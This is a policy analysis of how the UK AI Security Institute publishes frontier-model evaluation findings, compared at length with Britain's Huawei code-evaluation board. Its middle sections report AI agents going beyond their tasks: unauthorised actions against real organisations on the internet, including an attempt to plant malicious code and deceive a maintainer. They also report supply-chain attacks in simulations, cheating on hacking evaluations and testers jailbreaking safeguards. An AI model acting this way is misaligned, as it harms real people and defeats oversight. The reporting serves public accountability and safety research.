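The institute never set out a full justification for anonymity in one place, but it gave several reasons in different documents.

One reason was confidentiality. In its February 2024 policy, the institute said it would publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, explained that staff used one code name for each main AI company and another for each pre-release test, and saw sensitive information only if they needed it.

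Ministers have taken the same position. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had for Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on models or access because of "commercial and security sensitivities", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a web record of the exchange. He added that the institute aims to publish results where it can.

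Confidentiality is a good reason to protect an unreleased model, and the Trends Report includes results from some early versions. But it is a weak reason for using colours in place of model names in May 2024, because all five models were already public and the institute had attacked them through the standard interface open to any developer. Narayan's answer also protects companies that refuse access. Rowe records in *MPs on AI* that in 2024 the Commons science and technology committee asked the next government to name any such companies and report their reasons.

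The institute also wrote in the Trends Report that it meant to show broad trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". Naming the models could have misled customers about the product they were buying, because the institute had tested later versions of some of the older models, and some models had different safeguards from the public version.

The institute's refusal to certify products was closely related. In May 2024 it wrote that its work gave no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe", and in October it said the science was too young for certification. This is a reason for careful wording but not for anonymity, since the 2024 joint reports gave results for named models with a disclaimer.

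The last reason was security. The institute withheld details of its most dangerous tests to prevent misuse, which justifies hiding methods but has little bearing on whether to hide names. Still, a name can sometimes help an attacker. If the institute had named the system that was broken in ten minutes through a publicly known weakness, criminals would have known which one to try first.

The institute's wish to be a "constructive partner" to developers was behind all this. In October 2024, it listed that role as a benefit of independent testing, just after the benefit of verifying companies' claims about their own models. The two aims conflict when results are anonymous, because readers can't use a chart about Provider 1 to check a company's claim that its safeguards are strong.

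The institute's dependence on developers for access probably also contributed to the anonymity. In the same article, it asked them for versions without safeguards, the ability to retrain models and regular technical talks. Fourteen months later, it wrote in the Trends Report that it often could not retrain models through the developers' services, but didn't name the companies. However, it also left out the names of open-weight models, which it could access without the developers' help. It therefore seems to have had a general policy of not naming models, whether Chinese or American. That is more even-handed than CAISI, which three months earlier had given DeepSeek's failure rates by name and averaged the American ones.

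### What one result is worth to different readers

The institute found that one recent model's protection against biological misuse lasted 30 minutes, while another company's lasted more than ten times as long. A university choosing an AI assistant for its biology department would learn from this that its choice of supplier could matter a great deal, but not which supplier to choose. It could ask each bidder for the institute's findings on its model. The company with the stronger safeguards would probably be happy to share them, but the other could refuse, citing confidentiality.

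The result is more useful to a legislator. It shows that voluntary effort leaves some products much less protected than others, which is a reasonable argument for a minimum standard, and legislators can write a general rule without knowing which companies were tested. But without a name, a committee can't summon Provider 1 to explain itself or check six months later whether it has done anything.

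For a rival developer, the result is useful mainly as a target. It shows that a competitor has built a defence that holds out for many hours, so customers and managers needn't accept one that fails in half an hour. If the institute gave the two companies their own timings, they may also recognise themselves in the result, and the weaker one would then know that it is behind and that nobody else can prove it.

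An expert would struggle to identify these two models, because the institute described them only as recent and from different companies. Other results are easier to trace. The institute reported that models began to average above 20% on apprentice-level hacking tasks in the last quarter of 2024. Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 both came out in that quarter, and the institute had already published scores for both at that level. An expert would suspect that the result came from Sonnet or o1, although other companies also released models around then.

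The chart of GPQA scores may reveal even more. It groups the models by provider, and developers often publish their own GPQA results, so a reader could compare the scores and try to match each group to a company. The scores won't match exactly, because testers use different settings. The May 2024 update has a similar weakness, since an outsider could have run the same public hacking challenges on likely models and looked for matching results. This anonymity hides the models' names better from ordinary customers than from specialists, who are most able to misuse the models.

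### Unfavourable findings without pressure

The best argument for anonymous and pooled results is that they got bad news published. A company has much less reason to object to a report that concerns everyone, and the institute could state without qualification that it had broken every system it tested. Pooling also shows what a report on a single model cannot, such as the pace of progress or how weakly capability and safety are related. A minister deciding how soon to prepare for AI-assisted hacking would probably find the trend more useful than any one company's score.

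The government also expected the institute's private cooperation with companies to reduce risks. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the institute's findings strengthen safeguards in real systems and help companies make deployment decisions. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that close collaboration "enables information-sharing to mitigate risks", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their work with the institute support this for those two companies.

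But the companies that respond well to private advice are the ones that least need public pressure. A developer that ignores the institute loses nothing when its result is published under a letter instead of its name, and one that invests heavily in safeguards can't cite an official result that distinguishes it from the others. Outsiders also can't follow up on the findings. The Belfer Center's study of company responses could include only findings about an identifiable model or developer, so it had to leave out results like these.

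UK AISI kept its access to Anthropic's models after the joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which further weakens the case for anonymity. The institute could at least have named older models once their developers had replaced them. By then the names would have been of little use to an attacker, and customers could still have learned from them which companies had improved.

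## The UK institute's named reports on American models in 2026

In April 2026, four months after its Trends Report, which didn't name the models it covered, UK AISI published a report on a single American model and named it in the title. By early December it had published at least six findings on named models from Anthropic and OpenAI, all without its American counterpart.

| Published | Models | Main result | Kind of finding |
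|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | First model to complete a simulated attack on a company network | Capability |
| Late April or early May | GPT-5.5 | Second model to complete a simulated attack | Capability |
| 13 May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | First model to complete both of the institute's simulations | Capability |
| August | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet | Behaviour |
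| 28 September | GPT-6 Astra | More unauthorised attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models | Behaviour |
| 1 December | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Took over a hardened network in every completed run | Capability |

The two behaviour findings concern what a model does, unasked, while working on a legitimate task, so they are separate from the capability and safeguard findings. Developers probably like this kind of finding least, because the problem affects honest customers too.

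### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the institute published its report within two weeks. Only selected organisations could use the model, so most readers could not check Anthropic's description of it themselves.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at separate expert-level hacking challenges. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025. The report also covers The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network that the institutes later used to test Kimi K3. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

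The institute did not give a cost in money. It capped each attempt at 100 million tokens and found that the model was still making progress at that point, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better.

Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary computers, so the institute warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The institute also qualified the model's successes, saying that because the simulated networks had no defenders, it could not "say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems and not just weak ones.

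The report on GPT-5.5 came out two or three weeks later. UK AISI called the model one of the strongest it had tested on hacking. On 13 May the institute published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version did better than GPT-5.5, completing The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

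Ten attempts are too few to measure such an improvement precisely. A model with a long-run success rate of 45% would complete three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The first success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress. In July the institute reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so some of the scores may be slightly too high.

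### The Astra models and a harder network

The institute then built a series of harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones. Its designers did not plant a route through it, so a model has to find one they did not know about.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in eleven, and the twelfth stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

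Twelve successes in twelve runs are much more informative than three in ten. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve.

The attacks were also cheap enough that many criminals could afford to try them repeatedly. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that the model's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

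The institute stated several limits. It tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with them. Nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the error can't explain the difference between its result and those of the Astra models. The error may still have made the network easier to attack than a real one with the same controls.

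OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, three months before the Zero Energy report, so the report came too late to influence the launch, though it could still help everyone else prepare. The National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

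### Actions that nobody authorised

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, from August, is the most unusual in the series because it criticises both the models and the institute. It describes a comparison of two test networks in which seven models made 122 attempts in late July. The testers had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the developers' filters. In ten of the runs, an AI agent went beyond its task and acted against real people and organisations.

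The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who rejected the code. The institute found no evidence that any of the attempts caused harm, but acknowledged that harm had sometimes been narrowly avoided.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one of its 35 runs, so the other nine runs must have involved Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total. These figures aren't reliable estimates of how often either model misbehaves. Some Mythos 5 agents found and reused material that an earlier one had left online, so the runs weren't independent. The institute had also set up some tasks incorrectly, which made them appear impossible to complete within the rules. But Mythos 5 sometimes broke the rules even when it had the instructions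 it needed.

The institute accepted much of the blame. It had been too slow to reconsider its policy on internet access as models improved, and it had no live monitoring that could have stopped the agents. It did not know when the agents understood that their targets were real. It planned an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models.

The institute was not entirely free to choose whether to publish, because silence would have been risky. The malicious code had appeared on a public website, and the institute had to notify the website's owner and the people affected. However, it could have described the incident without naming the company whose model caused most of the trouble, just as it left out company names when it reported jailbreak results in the Trends Report.

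UK AISI reported its next critical finding on 28 September: in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised "supply-chain" attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI had published the institute's first results from these simulations in the model's system card on launch day. The institute's own report came 25 days later and added the comparison with older models.

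### Few results on safeguards

None of the six reports is mainly about safeguards, although breaking them is a large part of the institute's work. The clearest result of 2026 on a recognisable product reached the public through a newspaper feature in May, when The Star reported that the institute's testers had got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The model then gave them hacking advice. The testers report such problems to the companies. The article also says that another system gave the testers instructions for making a lethal mixture, but the journalists agreed not to name the system for safety reasons.

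In February the institute announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems". Its summary did not name any of those systems, continuing the practice of its Trends Report. In 2024, by contrast, the institute published the success rates of its attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In its own tests of jailbreaks for hacking, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company's own set of jailbreaks may not include the ones a determined attacker would invent. The institute is well placed to check OpenAI's claims, but its list of posts includes no separate report on Astra's safeguards. It could publish how long its testers needed to break them and keep the method secret, as the six-hour figure for ChatGPT shows.

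### Where the reports agree with the developers

The capability findings mostly support what the developers had already said. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, and the institute agreed that it was a step up from earlier models. But Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, concluded that it was still unclear whether the model posed the fundamental threat that Anthropic claimed, because the institute's tests did not cover well-defended systems.

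The December report confirms OpenAI's position more fully. OpenAI gives a model its highest hacking rating, "Critical", if the model can do either of two things without human help: find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and the institute wrote that the Zero Energy results supported the rating for both Astra models.

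This agreement was useful because outside evidence had been mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests frontier models, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws but had not successfully attacked "fully hardened targets". The two results are compatible if the testers meant different things by "hardened", since Zero Energy had strong controls but no defenders. The public also benefits from knowing that a company has not understated a danger. Still, confirming that a model is as powerful as its developer says is unlikely to damage the institute's relationship with the developer. OpenAI must take precautions because of the rating, but customers also learn from it that the product is exceptionally capable.

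The report of 28 September comes closest to contradicting OpenAI. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quoted OpenAI's claim that Astra excels at "respecting task boundaries" and contrasted it with outside tests in which the model broke them. OpenAI had made a similar claim in its system card, but the institute found the opposite in its simulations.

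OpenAI may still be right about Astra's behaviour on average, because the institute tested only one kind of situation. But the institute's comparison suggests that an older OpenAI model would have been safer in that situation.

Anthropic had itself disclosed that some Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during tests, as Sandle reported for Reuters. The August report does not refute a specific claim by the company, but it made the problem look more serious because the UK institute had seen a model deceive real people to complete its task.

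### No named report on a Google DeepMind model

The institute appears not to have published a named report on a model from Google DeepMind, the closest thing to a British developer. No title in UK AISI's list of posts up to 26 October mentions one, and the December report covers only OpenAI models. The April report's chart of results on The Last Ones doesn't include Google's models even for comparison. All nine models shown are from Anthropic or OpenAI.

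Google DeepMind gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 and signed a research memorandum with it in December 2025. The institute's testers have also found major gaps in Gemini's safeguards, so a lack of access is not a good explanation. A suspicious reader could conclude that the institute is protecting a London-based laboratory.

The list also contains no named report on a model from xAI, Meta or Microsoft, so the institute is treating Google DeepMind like every other Western developer except Anthropic and OpenAI. It may simply have concentrated on the models that were best at hacking, and those two companies' models led its tests in the spring. It wrote in the December report that it expected to test models from other laboratories. A named report on a Gemini model with weak safeguards would be a much better test of its impartiality than another one on Claude or ChatGPT.

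### What Britain wants from the same companies

The government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, on the day the institute changed its name, and signed others with OpenAI and Google DeepMind later that year. Fortune (2025) reported that the Anthropic partnership was the government's first of its kind and was not exclusive. Together, the memoranda cover investment in Britain and the use of AI in public services as well as work on security.

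A minister who wants a company to build data centres in Britain, or to improve a government website, has a reason to avoid a public quarrel with it. The institute has its own reasons. Its Incident Report describes it as a "trusted testing partner", which is why it can switch off filters that ordinary customers cannot. It also does joint research with the companies it tests. In 2025 it worked with Anthropic on the risks of corrupted training data, and in May 2026 it began a collaboration with Microsoft that includes testing safeguards.

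There is little sign so far that these ties have kept critical findings from the public. The institute published the August and September reports while the memoranda were in force. In October the Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would contribute credits to a new British laboratory, so neither company had punished Britain commercially. But nobody outside the institute knows what it decided not to publish.

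The institute's access still depends on voluntary agreements. Narayan, the AI minister, told Sandle that these covered almost every frontier model, and described the access as a window into the development of frontier AI. He was willing to consider regulation if it seemed a better way to achieve the government's aims, but he did not propose any. A few weeks later, the White House cut off part of the institute's access.

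### Washington asks to test first

Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before releasing the model in September, and at first this seemed to be the company's own decision. On 24 September, Politico reported that ONCD, the White House's cyber office, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

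The London newspaper City AM followed up on 25 September with *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*. Koopman (2026) wrote that the request threatened Britain's "prized early access" and that Anthropic appeared to have complied already. She quoted the explanation a senior American official had given Politico: "Because they're American companies". The official added that the United States had followed this policy with every new frontier model and wanted to secure American systems before sharing models with partners.

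There is a reasonable case for this order of testing. A model that can find unknown flaws gives whoever has it first an advantage, and each additional organisation with an unprotected version is another place where someone could steal or misuse it. The institute had also just reported losing control of its own agents on the open internet, though the American official did not mention this. But Henry de Zoete, by then the institute's director, said his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. Unless American testers had already finished with that model, the policy can't have been as settled as the official suggested.

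De Zoete acknowledged that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1 but said it kept "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers". The Cabinet Office had already given a similar reassurance about Anthropic. Neither reply made clear whether ministers had accepted the American request.

Neither company would discuss the request with the press. Anthropic turned down Politico, OpenAI turned down Bloomberg, and officials at the White House did not reply to either outlet. Anthropic had written in its announcement of Mythos 5.1 that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to include international partners "as quickly as possible".

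Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, called the request the institute's second blow in a month. Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It is unclear whether the institute received any of these three models before their release. If not, it missed the chance to report faults before launch.

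A tester can lose access by offending a developer, but the institute apparently lost some because of a foreign government's decision, which being gentler with Anthropic would not have prevented. The restriction did not stop the institute from criticising an American model. It published its report on Astra's unauthorised attacks four days after Politico's story.

### Access after the American reversal

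On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had lifted the restriction and that American developers could again give the institute early access. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credited the change to private lobbying by Narayan. Its summary of the *Telegraph*'s story calls the original decision an order, while the September reports describe a request. The summary also lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models the institute could test again. If that is accurate, the White House was able to interrupt a British government body's access to a London laboratory's models because the laboratory's owner is American.

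Narayan did not become noticeably more polite about the companies in return. Butcher reported that the minister was preparing a speech for 12 October warning that frontier laboratories must strengthen their security and could not be left to regulate themselves. Trump had argued that the laboratories should largely be left to do so.

The December report shows that the institute had access to OpenAI's models again, or had never fully lost it. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled, which required OpenAI's cooperation. The report does not establish whether the institute had the model before release.

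The institute's post of 23 October examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had misbehaved in July. Its list of posts up to 26 October contains no named results for the newer Mythos 5.1 or for Claude Opus 5.5, and it is unclear whether the institute has received either model since the reversal.

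## Britain's Huawei evaluation centre, 2010 to the 5G ban

Long before it tested AI models, the British government published blunt technical criticism of a company whose cooperation it needed. An official board reported every year from 2015 to 2021 on network equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer. Most of the evidence came from engineers employed by Huawei. The case is a good test of access dependence because outsiders could not inspect Huawei's source code without the company's help.

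### A test centre on Huawei's payroll

Huawei came to prominence in Britain in 2004, when it won work on BT's major network upgrade. It later sold equipment to most of the other big operators. The government wanted some assurance that this equipment did not threaten national security. Under arrangements agreed with the government in 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, that November.

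According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015), Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff, while the intelligence agency GCHQ arranged their security clearance and led the selection of senior managers. Staff needed the same level of clearance as intelligence officers. The centre's managing director until 2015 had worked at GCHQ for 40 years. Two GCHQ officials and a Huawei executive interviewed his successor, who came from Microsoft. The centre had 25 staff in 2014 and 39 by the end of 2019.

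The staff studied Huawei's source code and tested the equipment by itself and in copies of the operators' networks. They completed five single-product evaluations in 2014 and 42 in 2019. GCHQ's cyber security arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wanted them to examine every relevant product at least every two years.

The centre had less complete access to Huawei's code than it appeared to have. For years Huawei's headquarters sent only the code it thought belonged to the features British operators had bought. Huawei finished delivering full packages in late 2017, seven years after the centre opened, and every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

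### Parliament's doubts and the Oversight Board

In June 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee published *Foreign involvement in the critical national infrastructure* (2013). The Register (2013) reported that the committee questioned what it called a "self-policing arrangement" and thought GCHQ should run the centre. According to the National Security Adviser's review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (UK Government, 2013), the committee wanted, at the very least, stronger oversight and more government involvement in choosing the staff.

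The adviser chose the milder option of leaving the centre inside Huawei. The review judged the centre independent enough and concluded that this arrangement was the best way to keep complete access to the company's products, code and engineers. The government therefore accepted a tester paid by Huawei to keep that access. In return, the review recommended an Oversight Board, which began work in early 2014.

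Ciaran Martin of GCHQ chaired the Board, with a senior Huawei executive as his deputy. The other members came from government departments, Huawei, BT and Vodafone. The Board tried to reach consensus, but GCHQ could settle any disagreement. The government paid the accountants Ernst & Young to check each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering with the centre's budget, staffing or reports.

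The Board's terms of reference did not guarantee publication. The Board reported to the National Security Adviser, who decided who else would see its reports. Members had to keep what they learned confidential, but the terms said this did not override the duty to report. The government still published all seven reports, and the Board stated several times that it did not need a secret annex.

### From assurance to "limited assurance"

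In 2015 the Board concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that any risks from Huawei's equipment "have been sufficiently mitigated". It repeated this in its *2016 Annual Report* (2016) and, at least in the summary, in its 2017 report. Its verdicts became less favourable with the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018).

| Report | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 2015, 2016 and 2017 | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
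| July 2018 | Only limited assurance that risks had been sufficiently mitigated |
| March 2019 | Only limited assurance for the long term; no material progress by Huawei |
| September 2020 | Only limited assurance for the long term; limited progress |
| June 2021 | Specific faults repaired, but "no overall improvement" in quality |

Warning signs appeared long before the 2018 verdict. GCHQ had demanded better control of Huawei's software development in 2010. In 2011 the centre tried and failed to reproduce Huawei's programs from the code it had received. In 2016 it described many of the underlying problems in a report for the NCSC, and Huawei rejected the findings. The Board's first annual report mentioned none of the failed attempts. In 2017 the Board described the incomplete code and the failure to reproduce programs, and acknowledged that these limited its assurance, but kept its favourable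 summary.

The Board may have been too lenient in those years, perhaps to protect a working relationship. It may also have needed more time, since the centre was small and did not yet have all the code. In hindsight, though, the 2015 report was more reassuring than the evidence justified.

The *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) explained that "limited assurance" was a judgement about whether Britain could manage the risks of Huawei's equipment in the long run. It did not mean that British networks were unsafe. The report found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering, but the NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. Even so, a briefing by the law firm Skadden, *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), called the report the most detailed public statement of concern about Huawei's security by any government up to then.

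### Programs that nobody could rebuild

The centre's most basic problem was that it could not be sure it was inspecting the right code. A manufacturer compiles source code into a binary, the machine-readable program that the equipment runs. If the binary came from code other than what the centre inspected, the inspection revealed very little about the equipment. The centre therefore tried to compile the source code itself and compare the result with the binary that Huawei shipped.

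By the time of the 2018 report, this worked for one of four pilot products, a piece of broadband equipment. A year later, no British operator had been able to install that version because it was incompatible with other software in their networks. The centre blamed Huawei's disorderly methods. The computers that compiled the programs still held leftovers from earlier jobs, and some of the tools could produce different results from the same code.

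The *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* reported that the centre had matched eight builds. But this relied on a special Huawei project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted that it would last. Huawei was also supplying five versions of its 5G base station to four British operators, so the centre had to repeat much of its work for each version.

### Seventy copies of one component

The centre also compared two versions of the software in Huawei's 4G base station. Huawei had expected the later version to benefit from its improved methods. The centre's engineers looked at OpenSSL, a free component that many programs use to encrypt their communications. Its developers regularly fix security flaws, so a manufacturer should keep one copy and update it whenever a new version comes out.

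| OpenSSL in the 4G base station | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70, from 4 releases | 6, from 2 releases |
| Partial copies | 304, from 14 releases | 17, from 3 releases |
| Releases found as small fragments | 10 | 10 |

Huawei had clearly tidied up, but the later version still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006, so an attacker would not have needed to find a new one.

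The centre also looked for unsafe versions of commands that copy or format data in memory. These versions do not check whether the data fits, so an attacker who sends too much may be able to overwrite other parts of the program. Huawei's own rules prohibited them. On a circuit board that handled traffic from outside, the centre counted about 1,200 uses of unsafe commands and more than 8,400 of safe ones, so roughly one in eight was unsafe.

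In some of the code, programmers had defined commands with "safe" in their names that ran the unsafe versions. The Board wrote that developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

Huawei also relied on another company's old operating system, which was due to lose regular support in 2020. All programs running on it shared the same memory, so a flaw in one could expose the rest. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards. They dealt with another 35% in 2020, and 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left 25% outstanding.

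In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment, and operators had to take what the Board called "extraordinary action" to protect their networks. Huawei patched the flaws on time, but in doing so added a command that could switch off other protections.

### Who learned of a flaw, and when

The Board published the number, causes and broad types of flaws, but not instructions for exploiting them. The centre found several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018 and sent the details privately to the operators. Since 2012 it had routinely informed the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. For a flaw of national importance, it could delay giving Huawei the full details, as it did in 2019.

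This protected customers' interests better than the usual practice with closed AI models. But the centre's task was easier than an AI institute's, because it could brief a few telecoms operators in confidence, which is impossible with millions of users.

The annual reports also let readers check whether criticism led to repairs. In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report*, Huawei said it took the concerns "very seriously" and pointed to a transformation programme with an initial budget of $2 billion. The Board called the money a proposed budget for "as yet unspecified activities" and noted that Huawei had made similar promises since 2012 without any visible improvement.

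The *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) reported that Huawei had effectively repaired all the vulnerabilities the centre reported in 2020, but that the centre kept finding new problems of the same general kind. Publicity and official pressure got individual faults fixed but did not make Huawei's engineering good. The public can still learn much more about these faults than about most faults in AI models, for which the Belfer Center usually found no recorded response.

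### Why Huawei tolerated the criticism

Priezkalns, a former risk manager at a national telecoms company, wrote that Huawei accepted the arrangement because it hoped to profit as a dominant supplier to rich countries. Britain's approval was probably worth more to Huawei because other allies had withheld theirs. By 2013 a committee of the US Congress had warned against Huawei's equipment and Australia had excluded the company from its national broadband network, as Mobile World Live reported.

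The British state held most of the leverage, although the arrangement rested on an agreement rather than a dedicated law. The Board could not tell operators what to buy, but ministers could advise them to stop buying from Huawei, which would have cost the company far more than a bad report. The NCSC could also direct repairs to equipment already in use, and did so once in 2019.

The centre's staff supplied the evidence, the NCSC assessed it, and the Board signed the public report, so the staff did not have to publish criticism of their employer on their own authority. Huawei's representatives on the Board signed too, because the Board adopted its reports unanimously. They had little to gain from refusing, since GCHQ had the right to decide disputes.

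Huawei had some influence over the text. The Board left two annexes out of its first report for commercial reasons, and in 2019 it promised to keep considering the company's objections that particular matters were commercially sensitive, as long as it could still report on risks to British security. But it published the OpenSSL figures, which must have embarrassed a company trying to sell 5G equipment around the world.

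The arrangement came under strain in 2020, when Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks. That year Huawei was late in delivering six of nine pieces of hardware, compared with five of 30 the year before. A contractual dispute also limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre would examine, and Huawei was late in renewing the letter that gave the centre's director authority to run it. Huawei may have become less helpful once it had less to gain, but the pandemic may explain some of the delays, and the Board attributed the dispute to uncertainty about a new telecoms security bill. Huawei also continued to repair its equipment.

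### No equivalent report on Ericsson or Nokia

The Board's remit covered only Huawei. Its main European competitors, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland, do not appear to have faced a comparable annual report in Britain. No domestic supplier did either, and by then Britain had no large manufacturer of mobile network equipment.

There was a reasonable security argument for treating Huawei differently. A hostile government might press a Chinese supplier to misuse its position in British networks, and ministers worried much less about Sweden or Finland doing so. But the defects the Board described, such as old copies of OpenSSL, were ordinary bad engineering. Criminals or any foreign intelligence service could exploit them just as easily in Finnish equipment as in Chinese equipment.

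The Board measured Huawei against good industry practice but published no results for other suppliers, so readers could not tell whether Huawei was unusually careless or the whole industry had these problems. In 2021 the Board wrote that the telecoms security bill should improve the security of "all vendor equipment", which suggests that officials thought other suppliers' equipment could be more secure too.

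CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek at least included some American reference models, though it gave only averages for their safeguards. In both cases, the government's most detailed published criticism was of a Chinese company, so the Huawei reports do not prove that Britain would publish equally harsh findings about a domestic or allied supplier. But the centre depended on Huawei for code, equipment and salaries and still published harsh findings, so needing a company's cooperation does not by itself stop a government tester from criticising it.

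### American sanctions and the 2020 decision

The sequence of events suggests that Britain removed Huawei from its 5G networks mainly because of American sanctions rather than the Board's findings. In January 2020, after two verdicts of "limited assurance", the government still allowed operators to use Huawei's equipment under restrictions. One condition was that the centre continue its work.

In May the United States tightened its export rules on products made abroad with American technology. The NCSC reviewed the consequences for Huawei, and on 14 July the government announced that operators would have to remove the company's equipment from 5G networks by 2027. Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei's overall security practices* reports that the decision followed this review.

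The NCSC feared that the new rules would make it impossible to provide enough assurance about some products. Huawei had already begun to replace American parts after sanctions in 2019, and the centre expected to need more effort and expertise to examine the redesigned hardware. The Board wrote in its 2020 report that it had no input into that year's policy decisions.

The findings probably still mattered indirectly. If Huawei had engineered its products carefully, the NCSC might have been more willing to trust the redesigned ones. Ministers may also have had diplomatic reasons that a technical board would not record. But the findings alone were not enough to cause the ban, because the same government had known about the defects in January and kept Huawei.

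The American sanctions also applied to the centre, because it belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, and it had trouble obtaining some testing tools as a result. In November 2020 Huawei moved it into a separate company so that it could continue. Another American decision, the White House's request to AI developers, disrupted a British tester's work in September 2026.

### What would work for AI models

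The reporting method would be the easiest part of the Huawei arrangement to copy. A board of officials, outside experts and large customers could publish a yearly assessment of each major AI developer. The developer could have representatives on the board but no veto. The board's confidentiality agreement could make an exception for the public report, as the Huawei terms did for the report to the National Security Adviser. An auditor could check whether companies or ministers had interfered with the testers.

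Such a board could judge the developer's methods as well as individual products. Huawei's base stations stay in service for years, but an AI model may be obsolete by the time an annual report comes out. A record of which warnings the developer had received and how quickly it had responded would still be useful then.

When an institute has tested an early version of an AI model, the developer could state in the published report whether it later released the same version, and list any changes. This would serve a similar purpose to the rebuilding tests.

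The technical evidence about an AI model would be weaker than the evidence about Huawei's code. Huawei's engineers could count the copies of OpenSSL and point to the faulty lines of code. Nobody can read a model's weights in that way, so testers mostly have to observe how the model behaves in a limited number of trials. A developer can object that the trials were unrealistic or that the result was bad luck, which is much harder to argue about a twelve-year-old flaw in a program.

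The biggest difference between the two systems is leverage. Both began with voluntary access, but Huawei needed British customers, who could turn to Ericsson or Nokia. American AI developers need Britain much less, and Britain has few alternatives to their best models. The US government has plenty of leverage over these developers, but it also has a much larger stake in their commercial success than Britain ever had in Huawei's.

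## Efforts by legislators and litigants to get findings published

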